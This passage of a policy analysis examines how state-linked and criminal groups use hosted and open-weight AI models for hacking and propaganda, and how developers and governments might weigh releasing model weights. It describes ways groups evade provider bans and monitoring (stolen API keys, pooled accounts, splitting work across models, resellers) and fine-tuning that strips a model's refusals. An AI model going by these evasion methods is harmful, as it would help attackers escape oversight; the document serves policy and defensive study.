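The same Anthropic report describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used Claude around the clock to search network appliance software for unknown flaws. The search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. The group did this work on a foreign company's computers, even though an intelligence service has good reason to hide such research from foreign companies.

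Whether GTG-10007 worked for a state is less clear. It collected foreign military documents, which is consistent with state work, and Anthropic calls the operation espionage. But two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan, one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the break-ins people carried out by hand were against victims inside China. The operators could have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

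Google sees similar behaviour on its own model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to help write software for managing what was probably a network of relays that hides where an attack comes from. Google inferred this from a setting that passed each connection through three relays, when an ordinary private network uses one. Google says it disables malicious accounts, but does not estimate how much work these groups lost.

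Microsoft and OpenAI published the first such list together in February 2024. It named five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft usually sees the victims' side of an operation, because it makes the software under attack. In July 2026 it described how someone was using hotel wifi to infect guests' devices, and called the method CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later recognised the same method in GTG-20006's work, and could connect it to a model because the group was using Anthropic's own.

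### Influence operations on hosted models

Propagandists need hosted models even less, because an open-weight model from 2023 writes English well enough for propaganda, but many still use hosted models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of one campaign invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. They asked ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets and for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. They also had it polish work reports describing how they tried to avoid detection, evidently without considering that an American company could read them.

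*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content network. Google's May report lists actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia that used Gemini to produce political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. Google had not found this material in circulation and judged that none of these attempts gave the campaigns a breakthrough.

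Banned groups can return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. A separate set of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and to look into what more they could automate with DeepSeek. Both groups used ChatGPT to plan their use of other models, including the open-weight DeepSeek, rather than choosing one model over another.

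### Groups that moved to open weights

CopyCop is the clearest case of a group moving away from a hosted model. In 2023 this Russian network used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Its sites included DC Weekly, the fake American news site that Wack and colleagues studied. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network had set up at least 200 new fake news sites that year. Recorded Future thought that an American living in Moscow very probably ran the network, with support from Russian military intelligence.

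The US Treasury had already explained why in December 2024, when it sanctioned the Moscow organisation behind part of this work. It said that military intelligence had paid for a server to host the organisation's AI tools, so as to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block them. This is rare direct evidence of a motive, and it fits the access view. CopyCop also valued privacy and permanence more than quality. Llama 3 was well over a year old when Recorded Future published, and had never been the best model in the world.

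APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, also changed models, but it gained less independence. It was the Russian group on the list Microsoft and OpenAI published in February 2024. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails to Ukrainian officials and attributed it to APT28 with moderate confidence. On a victim's computer, the malware used a language model to write commands for collecting files. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it sent its prompts to open-source models on Hugging Face. CERT-UA identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters.

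The weights of that model take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the malware could hardly have carried them. It had to call a server instead, and APT28 chose a public one belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that could have seen the requests and blocked them. SentinelOne, a security company, found more than 250 access keys in the malware, which suggests that its makers expected to lose some. A state that uses an open-weight model on someone else's server doesn't depend on the original developer, but the server's operator can still see what it does. APT28 may simply have picked a free service whose model wouldn't refuse.

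Nobody can show that a ban caused either change. OpenAI closed APT28's accounts more than a year before the malware appeared, and writing commands inside malware is a different task from the research the group had done with ChatGPT. The Treasury's statement is much stronger evidence of such a link for CopyCop.

### China's armed forces

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body, published a paper on a model called ChatBIT. According to a Reuters report that November, they had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could collect intelligence and support decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use but did not stop them. Meta called the work unauthorised and the model outdated.

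The ChatBIT paper shows only that researchers experimented with a model, and ChatBIT would serve an army poorly if it depended on it. Reuters reviewed Chinese military tenders from 2025 and found a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, though a tender shows only what a unit wants to buy. This evidence doesn't suggest that the army still needed an American model. It had used Llama while that was the best model available, and turned to a Chinese company once one had a model that was good enough.

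DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but a Chinese army unit could get them without a public release. The same is true of the GLM models from Zhipu, a company now called Z.ai. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the branch that the Chinese army set up in 2024 for network operations. If the two work together closely, the Cyberspace Force can get GLM-5.3 directly from Zhipu, and perhaps unpublished versions too, so publishing the weights would have given it almost nothing.

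### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that officials suspected the use of Artex, a Chinese security-testing tool. The House committees present the breaches as an early warning about Chinese models, but the suspected use of a Chinese tool does not establish that the Chinese state was responsible.

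No state has been named in the cyberattacks on South Korean banks. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike pointed to a possible Chinese-speaking actor who wanted money. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) calls the hacker unidentified. *금융권 해커, 중국 광둥성 26세 추정…홍콩 서버·딥시크 활용* (권, 2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong who mainly used DeepSeek. Police were still trying to find out whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

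The attacker's tools are poor evidence of who carried out the attack. Anyone, including a North Korean, can download Artex, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, a hosted American model, and ran the models in separate sessions of Claude Code, which can be set up to work with other companies' models. The name of an open-weight model in an attacker's files doesn't show where the model ran either, because DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell hosted access.

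In this case, a criminal was using GLM-5.3 against banks only about a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. If one criminal can adopt a new model that fast, an intelligence service can too.

Google's latest report also describes attacks whose targets alone don't prove that a government was behind them. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes an AI system that read new software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Its operator was mainly interested in French websites. Another system took part in break-ins at targets that included US aerospace organisations, which interest thieves as well as spies.

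### Why counting cases doesn't settle it

The public record contains many more cases of state groups using hosted models than local ones. It would look roughly like this whether state groups preferred hosted models or most of them had switched to local ones.

Providers can search their own logs for hosted misuse. Almost nobody can see a model running on a server inside an intelligence agency. The true number of cases is the known number divided by the share that someone discovers:

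true cases = known cases ÷ share discovered

Counts of known cases don't show whether hosted or local use is more common, because nobody knows what share of local use is discovered. Suppose researchers know of 30 hosted cases and 5 local ones, and providers catch half of all hosted use, so there are 60 hosted cases in total. If outsiders also discover half of the local cases, there are 10 of those, and hosted use is far more common. If they discover one in a hundred, there are 500, and local use is more common.

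The way each case came to light shows how lopsided discovery is.

| Case | Model and where it ran | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic's monitoring |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Claude, hosted | Anthropic's investigation |
| Chinese influence accounts, 2026 | ChatGPT, hosted | OpenAI could read their requests and work reports |
| APT28's malware | Qwen, on Hugging Face's servers | Ukraine recovered the malware |
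| CopyCop | Llama 3, on its own server | Public websites and a US government investigation |
| ChatBIT | Llama, retrained by the researchers | The researchers published a paper |

Every case in the bottom half of the table came to light through something that got outside the organization involved. An agency that uses a local model to translate stolen documents, and tells nobody, would never appear in such a table, even though that is the job for which local use makes the most sense.

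Hosted cases are a skewed sample as well. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, so it excludes anyone who ran a model privately or used Claude without getting caught. No Chinese provider is known to publish comparable reports. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, now assumes that every attacker uses AI for something, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, the documented cases are a tiny part of the total.

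Splitting work between models further hides it from providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one model, so each provider could see only part of the work. Claims to use a private model can also be false. An earlier *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described a hacking tool that its sellers advertised as an independent model, but it relied on commercial hosted models.

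Evidence collected from victims would be better. Companies that investigate break-ins sometimes recover the attacker's own tools, and an AI agent's settings normally include the address to which it sends requests. That address may belong to a provider, a rented server or the attacker's own network. If CrowdStrike, Google and CERT-UA recorded it for every state-linked case, they would have a sample that doesn't depend on what providers can see. The sample would still miss operators who leave nothing behind, whichever kind of model they used.

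Providers could also track groups after a ban to see how much it affected them. If the same people kept attacking the same targets at the same pace, the ban had little effect. If they went quiet for two months and came back with clumsier tools, it disrupted them substantially. If they came back using GLM-5.3, its published weights had let them get around the ban. Microsoft and Google can see whether attacks continue even when they can't see which model the group is using. Evidence from seized servers, court cases and defectors would also help, but no one can control when it becomes available.

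The cases so far support two modest conclusions. Some very capable state groups thought in 2025 and 2026 that a hosted model was worth the risk of exposure, which is hard to explain on the access view. At least one state also paid for its own server specifically to avoid being blocked, which is hard to explain on the substitutes view. The groups may have chosen differently because they had different jobs to do. CopyCop needed a steady supply of adequate text, which an old model could produce. GTG-20006 needed agents that could manage long technical operations, and for most of the period no open-weight model did this as well as hosted models. If this is the reason, reports on 2027 should show hacking groups leaving hosted services, because the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are now available.

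### What a provider can do against a state

A provider can read its customers' requests, which gives it a great advantage over almost anyone else investigating state-linked groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which an email address used to open a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, which helped link the account to groups already known to security companies. But requests about hacking often look the same whoever makes them. For example, users linked to China have told Gemini that they were security experts checking a router, which many real security experts do.

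Bans cause only short interruptions. Musser assumed that a propagandist needs at most two hours to recover from one. With a ban every week, that would be about 100 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks for one person. Hackers may not lose much more time. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and a group that keeps such files on its own machines can continue from a new account.

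Being discovered harms a group more than being banned. Anthropic published an alias of one GTG-20006 operator and the names of the group's malware, and it shared intelligence with the authorities. The victims can now find out what they lost, and Ukraine knows which drone makers Russia was interested in. This is the exposure cost in the uplift formula, and it matters to any intelligence service that works in secret, though it would matter less to North Korean thieves.

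*Regional blocks* keep out ordinary users more than spies. The leading American providers don't offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are in such places. But intelligence services already know how to disguise their location, and APT27 was using Gemini to help build tools for doing this.

*Identity checks* are harder to get past, and OpenAI has required them for some of its models since 2025. They work only if the person who passed the check is the one using the account. Google has found groups linked to China trying to open accounts in bulk, and pooling accounts from several providers so that losing any one matters less. Criminals also steal customers' access keys and sell them, and anyone who uses a stolen key appears to the provider to be the verified customer. One politically motivated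 hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, with his requests mixed in among those of the rightful owners.

A spy who buys access to a model through a reseller can hide from the provider, but the reseller can read the spy's requests. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their passwords.

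Limiting the best models to vetted customers seems to work better than any of these. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He never reached it, though he did get several customers' keys to ordinary models. His failure is weak evidence about what Russia's intelligence services could do, but it fits with the near absence of Fable and Mythos from Anthropic's cases.

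A provider can also withdraw one kind of help from everyone. Martin reports that in December 2026 Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. With a ban like this, the provider doesn't have to tell spies from researchers, but researchers lose the help too.

### The June 2026 export order

The bluntest approach was the US government's order of 12 June 2026 against foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. But no state group is known to have been using either model. GTG-20006 and the other groups used weaker Claude models, which the order did not cover.

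The order could have been worthwhile as prevention, since waiting for a state to misuse the best model is a bad plan, but how much it could prevent depended on how long foreign states couldn't get the same capability elsewhere. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than five months after the order, and in British tests that model did about as well as Mythos 5 at taking over simulated networks. Even a permanent and perfectly enforced ban would have denied foreign states that skill only until then. It would have denied them skills where open-weight models are further behind, such as writing exploits, for longer.

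Like any identity check, enforcement by nationality can also be evaded with stolen credentials. A foreign intelligence service that uses an American customer's stolen API key looks American to the provider. Such an order most reliably stops foreigners who use their own names, such as the foreign staff of American companies.

It may also have led other governments planning a two-year operation to prefer a slightly worse model that they can keep over a better one that the US government can turn off.

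## How the comparison should bear on decisions to release weights

A developer can't take back published weights, so before any state has used them, it has to estimate how much they will help states. It also has to consider everyone else who will get the model, including criminals and defenders.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues based their 2024 framework on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

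1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven misuse studies reviewed skipped a step or covered it only in part, and skipping step 2 can be enough to mislead. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without considering that the same information is on the internet.

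Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that writes exploits as well as GLM-5.3, and the best model already available to download is GLM-5.2. The state that might use it is Iran, which has skilled hackers but no leading AI developer.

1. *Threat.* An Iranian service wants to break into the computers of exiled journalists. It plans to turn each new browser fix into an exploit before the journalists update. It has a few experienced hackers and one server.
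2. *Existing risk.* The service can already trick people into revealing passwords, buy exploits, or open an account with a hosted model under a false name. It can also run GLM-5.2, which is much worse at this task.
3. *Existing defences.* Most browsers update themselves, and providers of hosted models refuse some requests and ban some accounts.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, and Epoch AI used it to attack real versions of Firefox. No public evidence shows an Iranian group doing the same.
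5. *Ease of defence.* Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. That would stop many of the new attacks, but not those on people who never update.
6. *Assumptions.* The service's hackers can use the model about as well as Epoch AI's researchers did, and they couldn't safely get the same help from a hosted model.

On these assumptions the marginal risk is considerable. If the service wanted English-language propaganda instead, step 2 would be almost enough to show that the marginal risk is small, because the service can already download a model that writes well enough.

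The assumption that hosted models are safer needs the most checking. Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts not to take it for granted, because the safeguards on closed models also fail.

### The American government's test

A 2023 executive order required the US government to study open weights. The result was NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

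- Open-weight models pose more of it than closed models do.
- They pose more of it than other technology does, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- Future open-weight models would add to what people can already do with published ones.

Because a risk has to meet all three conditions, a release must add something beyond what the best alternative offers, much as in the uplift formula. But NTIA compares types of technology rather than the options of one actor, which are what the uplift formula compares. For a spy who doesn't dare to use a hosted model, it is a poor substitute for an open-weight model with the same capabilities.

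NTIA concluded "that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" (Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024). It wanted the government to keep monitoring instead, and its recommendations included tracking how long open models take to match closed ones, developing benchmarks, and keeping restrictions available in case the evidence changed (Benton Institute, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*).

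NTIA admitted that this plan has a serious weakness, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, and evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release. The conclusion also predates GLM-5.3 by two years. An agency that applied the same three conditions to exploit writing today could easily conclude something different.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

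Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking with a terminal and security tools.

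Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This describes a North Korean or Iranian intelligence service quite well, although their paper mentions neither.

| Subject | Against other open-weight models | Against o3, OpenAI's hosted model |
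|---|---|---|
| Biology | Generally the best, mostly by small margins | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three |
| Hacking | Not compared | Equal or worse on every test |

The open-weight models in the biology tests were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In separate biology tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

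Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas, and more hacking knowledge didn't fix these problems. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They noted that a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

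This is good evidence that gpt-oss gave state hackers little help in August 2025, but weaker evidence of how much it differed from other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what a state could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

The choice of o3, by contrast, could make gpt-oss look less useful to a state than it is. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get through jailbreaks or harmless-looking requests. A state that fears the provider's logs would get less from o3 than that. The training set also contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, which an intelligence service might have. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it published enough detail for others to find these weaknesses.

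### The rules developers set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI associates this threshold with terrorism by non-state actors, so it does not cover state weapons programmes.

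A model reaches the "High" threshold for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The threshold doesn't depend on who the attacker is, and a model that reached it would help both states and criminals.

OpenAI also has a baseline that can move with its competitors' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. AiNews describes the same provision as letting OpenAI adjust its requirements when others release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. OpenAI still decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, but it may take competitors' latest models into account when deciding what safeguards the model needs.

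In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta explicitly considers both state and non-state attackers, separates skilled from unskilled ones, and sets its thresholds by how much uplift a model gives towards a catastrophe. It also tests each new model alongside a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies'. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed, it must update its risk report. This matters more now that Meta is publishing weights again. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that in August the company released the open model Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2.

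Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar clauses in 2025, though both have since revised their policies. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It also had a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers did the same.

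Meta applies the same standards to open and closed deployments. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower thresholds. They would judge a model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. They would also set the amount of testing by comparing the model with the best closed models: outside audits if it exceeds them, standard tests if it equals them, and lighter checks if it is well below them. For hacking by states, their approach is better, because a filter that stops a spy from using Meta's hosted service does nothing once the spy has the weights.

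### Two cautious releases in 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. At first, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Z.ai then widened access, and released the weights at the end of the month. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and admitted that it could not control the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

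Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework and so is partly praising itself. Still, the delay gave the company a last chance to change its mind, and that chance was probably worth more than the two weeks.

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by filtering hacking data out of its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the change on 24 October, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model. On Moonshot's own exploit test, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out, which happened on 4 November.

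The filter doubled the failure rate on that test, from 9.5% to 19%. This would hinder a hacker who gets only one try, but a state that tests exploits on its own machines can try again. At an 81% success rate, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. The attempts may not be independent, but the filtered model is clearly still good at the task.

How long such a filter lasts depends on when the developer applies it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models whose initial training excluded dangerous material strongly resisted later training on it. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, and Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in July. Filtering the later training can't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. A state could also add its own training on hacking.

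Filtering out only part of the data on a subject may do little, even in the initial training. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

### When every step looks small

Z.ai and Moonshot each judged one release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises concerns about small increases, and a simple example shows how these can add up. Suppose a state's hackers succeed in 2% of their attacks with the best model they can download, and developers follow a rule that a new model may add no more than 5 percentage points to that rate.

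| Release | Success rate | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12% | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 17% | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 22% | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 27% | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

A service that attacks 1,000 targets a year goes from 20 successes to 320, even though every developer obeyed the rule. The rule also rewards bad behaviour, because a company that already had the sixth model couldn't publish it straight away but could publish it after releasing five weaker versions.

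*A fixed baseline* solves this by comparing every model with the same starting point. With a limit of 15 points, the fourth release would fail. OpenAI's 2021 baseline works this way. But fixed baselines become outdated. Almost any good model of 2026 beats the tools of 2021, so the comparison can't distinguish a release that adds a lot to the models already available from one that adds nothing.

*An absolute threshold* applies regardless of what earlier models can do. If developers agreed never to publish a model that succeeds more than 25% of the time, the fifth release would exceed the limit. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't add up to a dangerous one. But if one developer breaks the agreement, withholding the next equally capable model protects hardly anyone. NTIA still warns that one unsafe open model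 does not justify publishing another. A second model with the same test scores may, for example, be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

*Cumulative accounting* adds up the effects of all releases over a period and subtracts what defenders have gained. If better defences cut the success rate by 3 points after each release, the state would end at 14% instead of 32%. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which developers periodically review the cumulative trend and set thresholds according to how much harm society can absorb. Cumulative accounting is the best of the three methods in principle, but someone has to track the effects of releases by every company in every country. The monitoring that NTIA recommended would be a start.

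The right figure depends on who is deciding. A single developer controls only its own 5 points, so it can reasonably ask what effect those 5 points have. A government can set a rule for all six releases, so it should consider all 30 points. The argument that a model adds almost nothing may justify releasing that model but still be a very poor basis for national policy.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at building exploits grew much more than Z.ai had intended, because it kept earning rewards for exploiting flaws during training. A developer therefore can't rely on its plans to predict what a model will be able to do, and has to test the finished model.

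### Delays, weaker attackers and rival publishers

A lag between closed and open models protects people only if they install the fixes that closed models help to produce. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw, the software's developer fixes it at once, and an open-weight model with the same skill comes out m months later. If a share r of the remaining vulnerable computers updates each month:

share still vulnerable = (1 − r)^m

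After a lag of five months, 17% of computers are still vulnerable if 30% of those not yet updated are updated each month, and 59% are still vulnerable if only 10% are. A further delay of two weeks, like Z.ai's, lowers these figures to 14% and 56%. Getting people to update faster would lower them far more. A delay also lets security partners use the new model to find flaws before attackers have it, which the formula leaves out.

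Developers are also mistaken to consider only the most capable attackers. Tse and colleagues describe four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like a developer's own. Published weights become available to all four at once. A release that gives China's intelligence services no additional help might still help Iran's a lot, or help criminals like the one who attacked South Korean banks.

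Finally, other developers may publish weights even if one developer withholds them. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about 12 weeks further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign hackers could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro even if American companies had published nothing, but without Chinese releases they would have had to use the American model. Neither country can hold open models back for long by itself, although China could currently delay them more than the United States could.

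Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* in July that Beijing was weighing the security risks of open weights against an innovation strategy that relies on them. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said that as open models approach the risks of Mythos, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". This is an outside researcher's forecast rather than Chinese policy.

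Official guidance in China has so far been milder. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wants developers and open-source communities to disclose risks, specify prohibited uses and agree on security duties. A foreign spy could ignore a ban on using GLM-5.3 for hacking, but would be hindered by a ban on publishing its weights. China's own intelligence services could presumably still get the model from Z.ai. A ban on publication would therefore reduce China's commercial influence abroad but take away little of its own capacity for espionage, which makes restrictions more plausible than they may seem.

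### What defenders and researchers gain

The benefits of a release should be judged by the same comparison as the risks, and NTIA defines them in the same way. If people could have got a benefit from a hosted service or an older open model, the new weights didn't provide it. For example, Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects. The scans are useful, but Z.ai could have run them without publishing the weights.

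Other benefits do depend on releasing the weights. Defenders can run an open model on their own systems to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did in July when hosted models refused its requests. A programme that gives vetted defenders access to hosted models could meet much of this need, but only if they join before an attack.

Researchers who study how a model works internally also need its weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier experiments. Some studies need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive. Weights alone aren't enough for all research, since tracing a bias to its source also requires the training data.

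Much of this research can use last year's open model, so a delay of a few months would do little harm to many researchers. The delay could seriously hurt some defenders, who may need the latest open model to respond to a new attack.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a model that writes exploits well, and no downloadable model is as good. The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars for the year after release. The probability is the chance that the release gives at least one state of that kind an important ability it would otherwise lack.

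| Kind of state | Probability | Extra harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| Russia, Iran and North Korea | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| States with few chips and skilled staff | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **180** |

If defenders, researchers and businesses would gain 150, publishing does 30 more harm than good, and the developer should keep the weights to itself.

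Most changes to the table don't affect the decision. If the United States and China gained nothing, the expected harm would still be 170. Doubling the probability for the states with few chips would raise the expected harm only to 190. But if the probability for Russia, Iran and North Korea fell below 32.5%, the developer should publish the weights.

That probability is the product of two others. Say there is an 80% chance that one of these states uses the model for serious attacks, and a 50% chance that neither a hosted model nor an older open one would have worked instead. The product is 40%. If hosted providers are bad at catching spies, the 50% might be 40%. The product is then 32%, the expected harm is 148, and publishing is the slightly better option.

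So the developer's best argument for publishing could be that its hosted rivals have poor security. That argument would be correct on the day of release, but the rivals might improve their security a month later, and the weights would still be public. A developer that is unsure about its rivals' security has a good reason to wait.

The case for publishing is much weaker once harm from criminals is counted. If criminals would add 90 to the expected harm, publishing would make sense only if the probability for Russia, Iran and North Korea fell below 10%.

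The developer can also consider delaying the release. With criminals again left out, the table uses an assumed 5% reduction in harm from two weeks of testing, and 30% from three months if defenders use the time well.

| Choice | Expected harm | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 180 | 150 | −30 |
| Publish after two weeks | 171 | 149 | −22 |
| Publish after three months, and defenders use the time | 126 | 135 | +9 |
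| Publish after three months, and defenders do nothing | 180 | 135 | −45 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A three-month delay in releasing the weights is the best choice if defenders use the time, but otherwise it is the worst. The developer can help defenders use the time by giving them early access to the model and money to fix the problems they find.

Finally, suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival will publish an equal model within days. The developer's choice then matters only in the other 30% of cases, so the expected net harm of publishing now falls from 30 to 9. The likelihood that someone else will publish anyway makes the decision less important, but it doesn't justify publishing, because the rival's release would bring the benefits as well as the harm.

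A rival's firm agreement to hold back changes the answer for a company that profits from publishing. If the company's own release would bring in 20 whatever the rival did, then without that agreement publishing would come out 11 ahead, even after counting all the harm to other people. With the agreement, publishing would come out 10 behind. An agreement between the two could therefore keep the model private even though neither would hold back alone.
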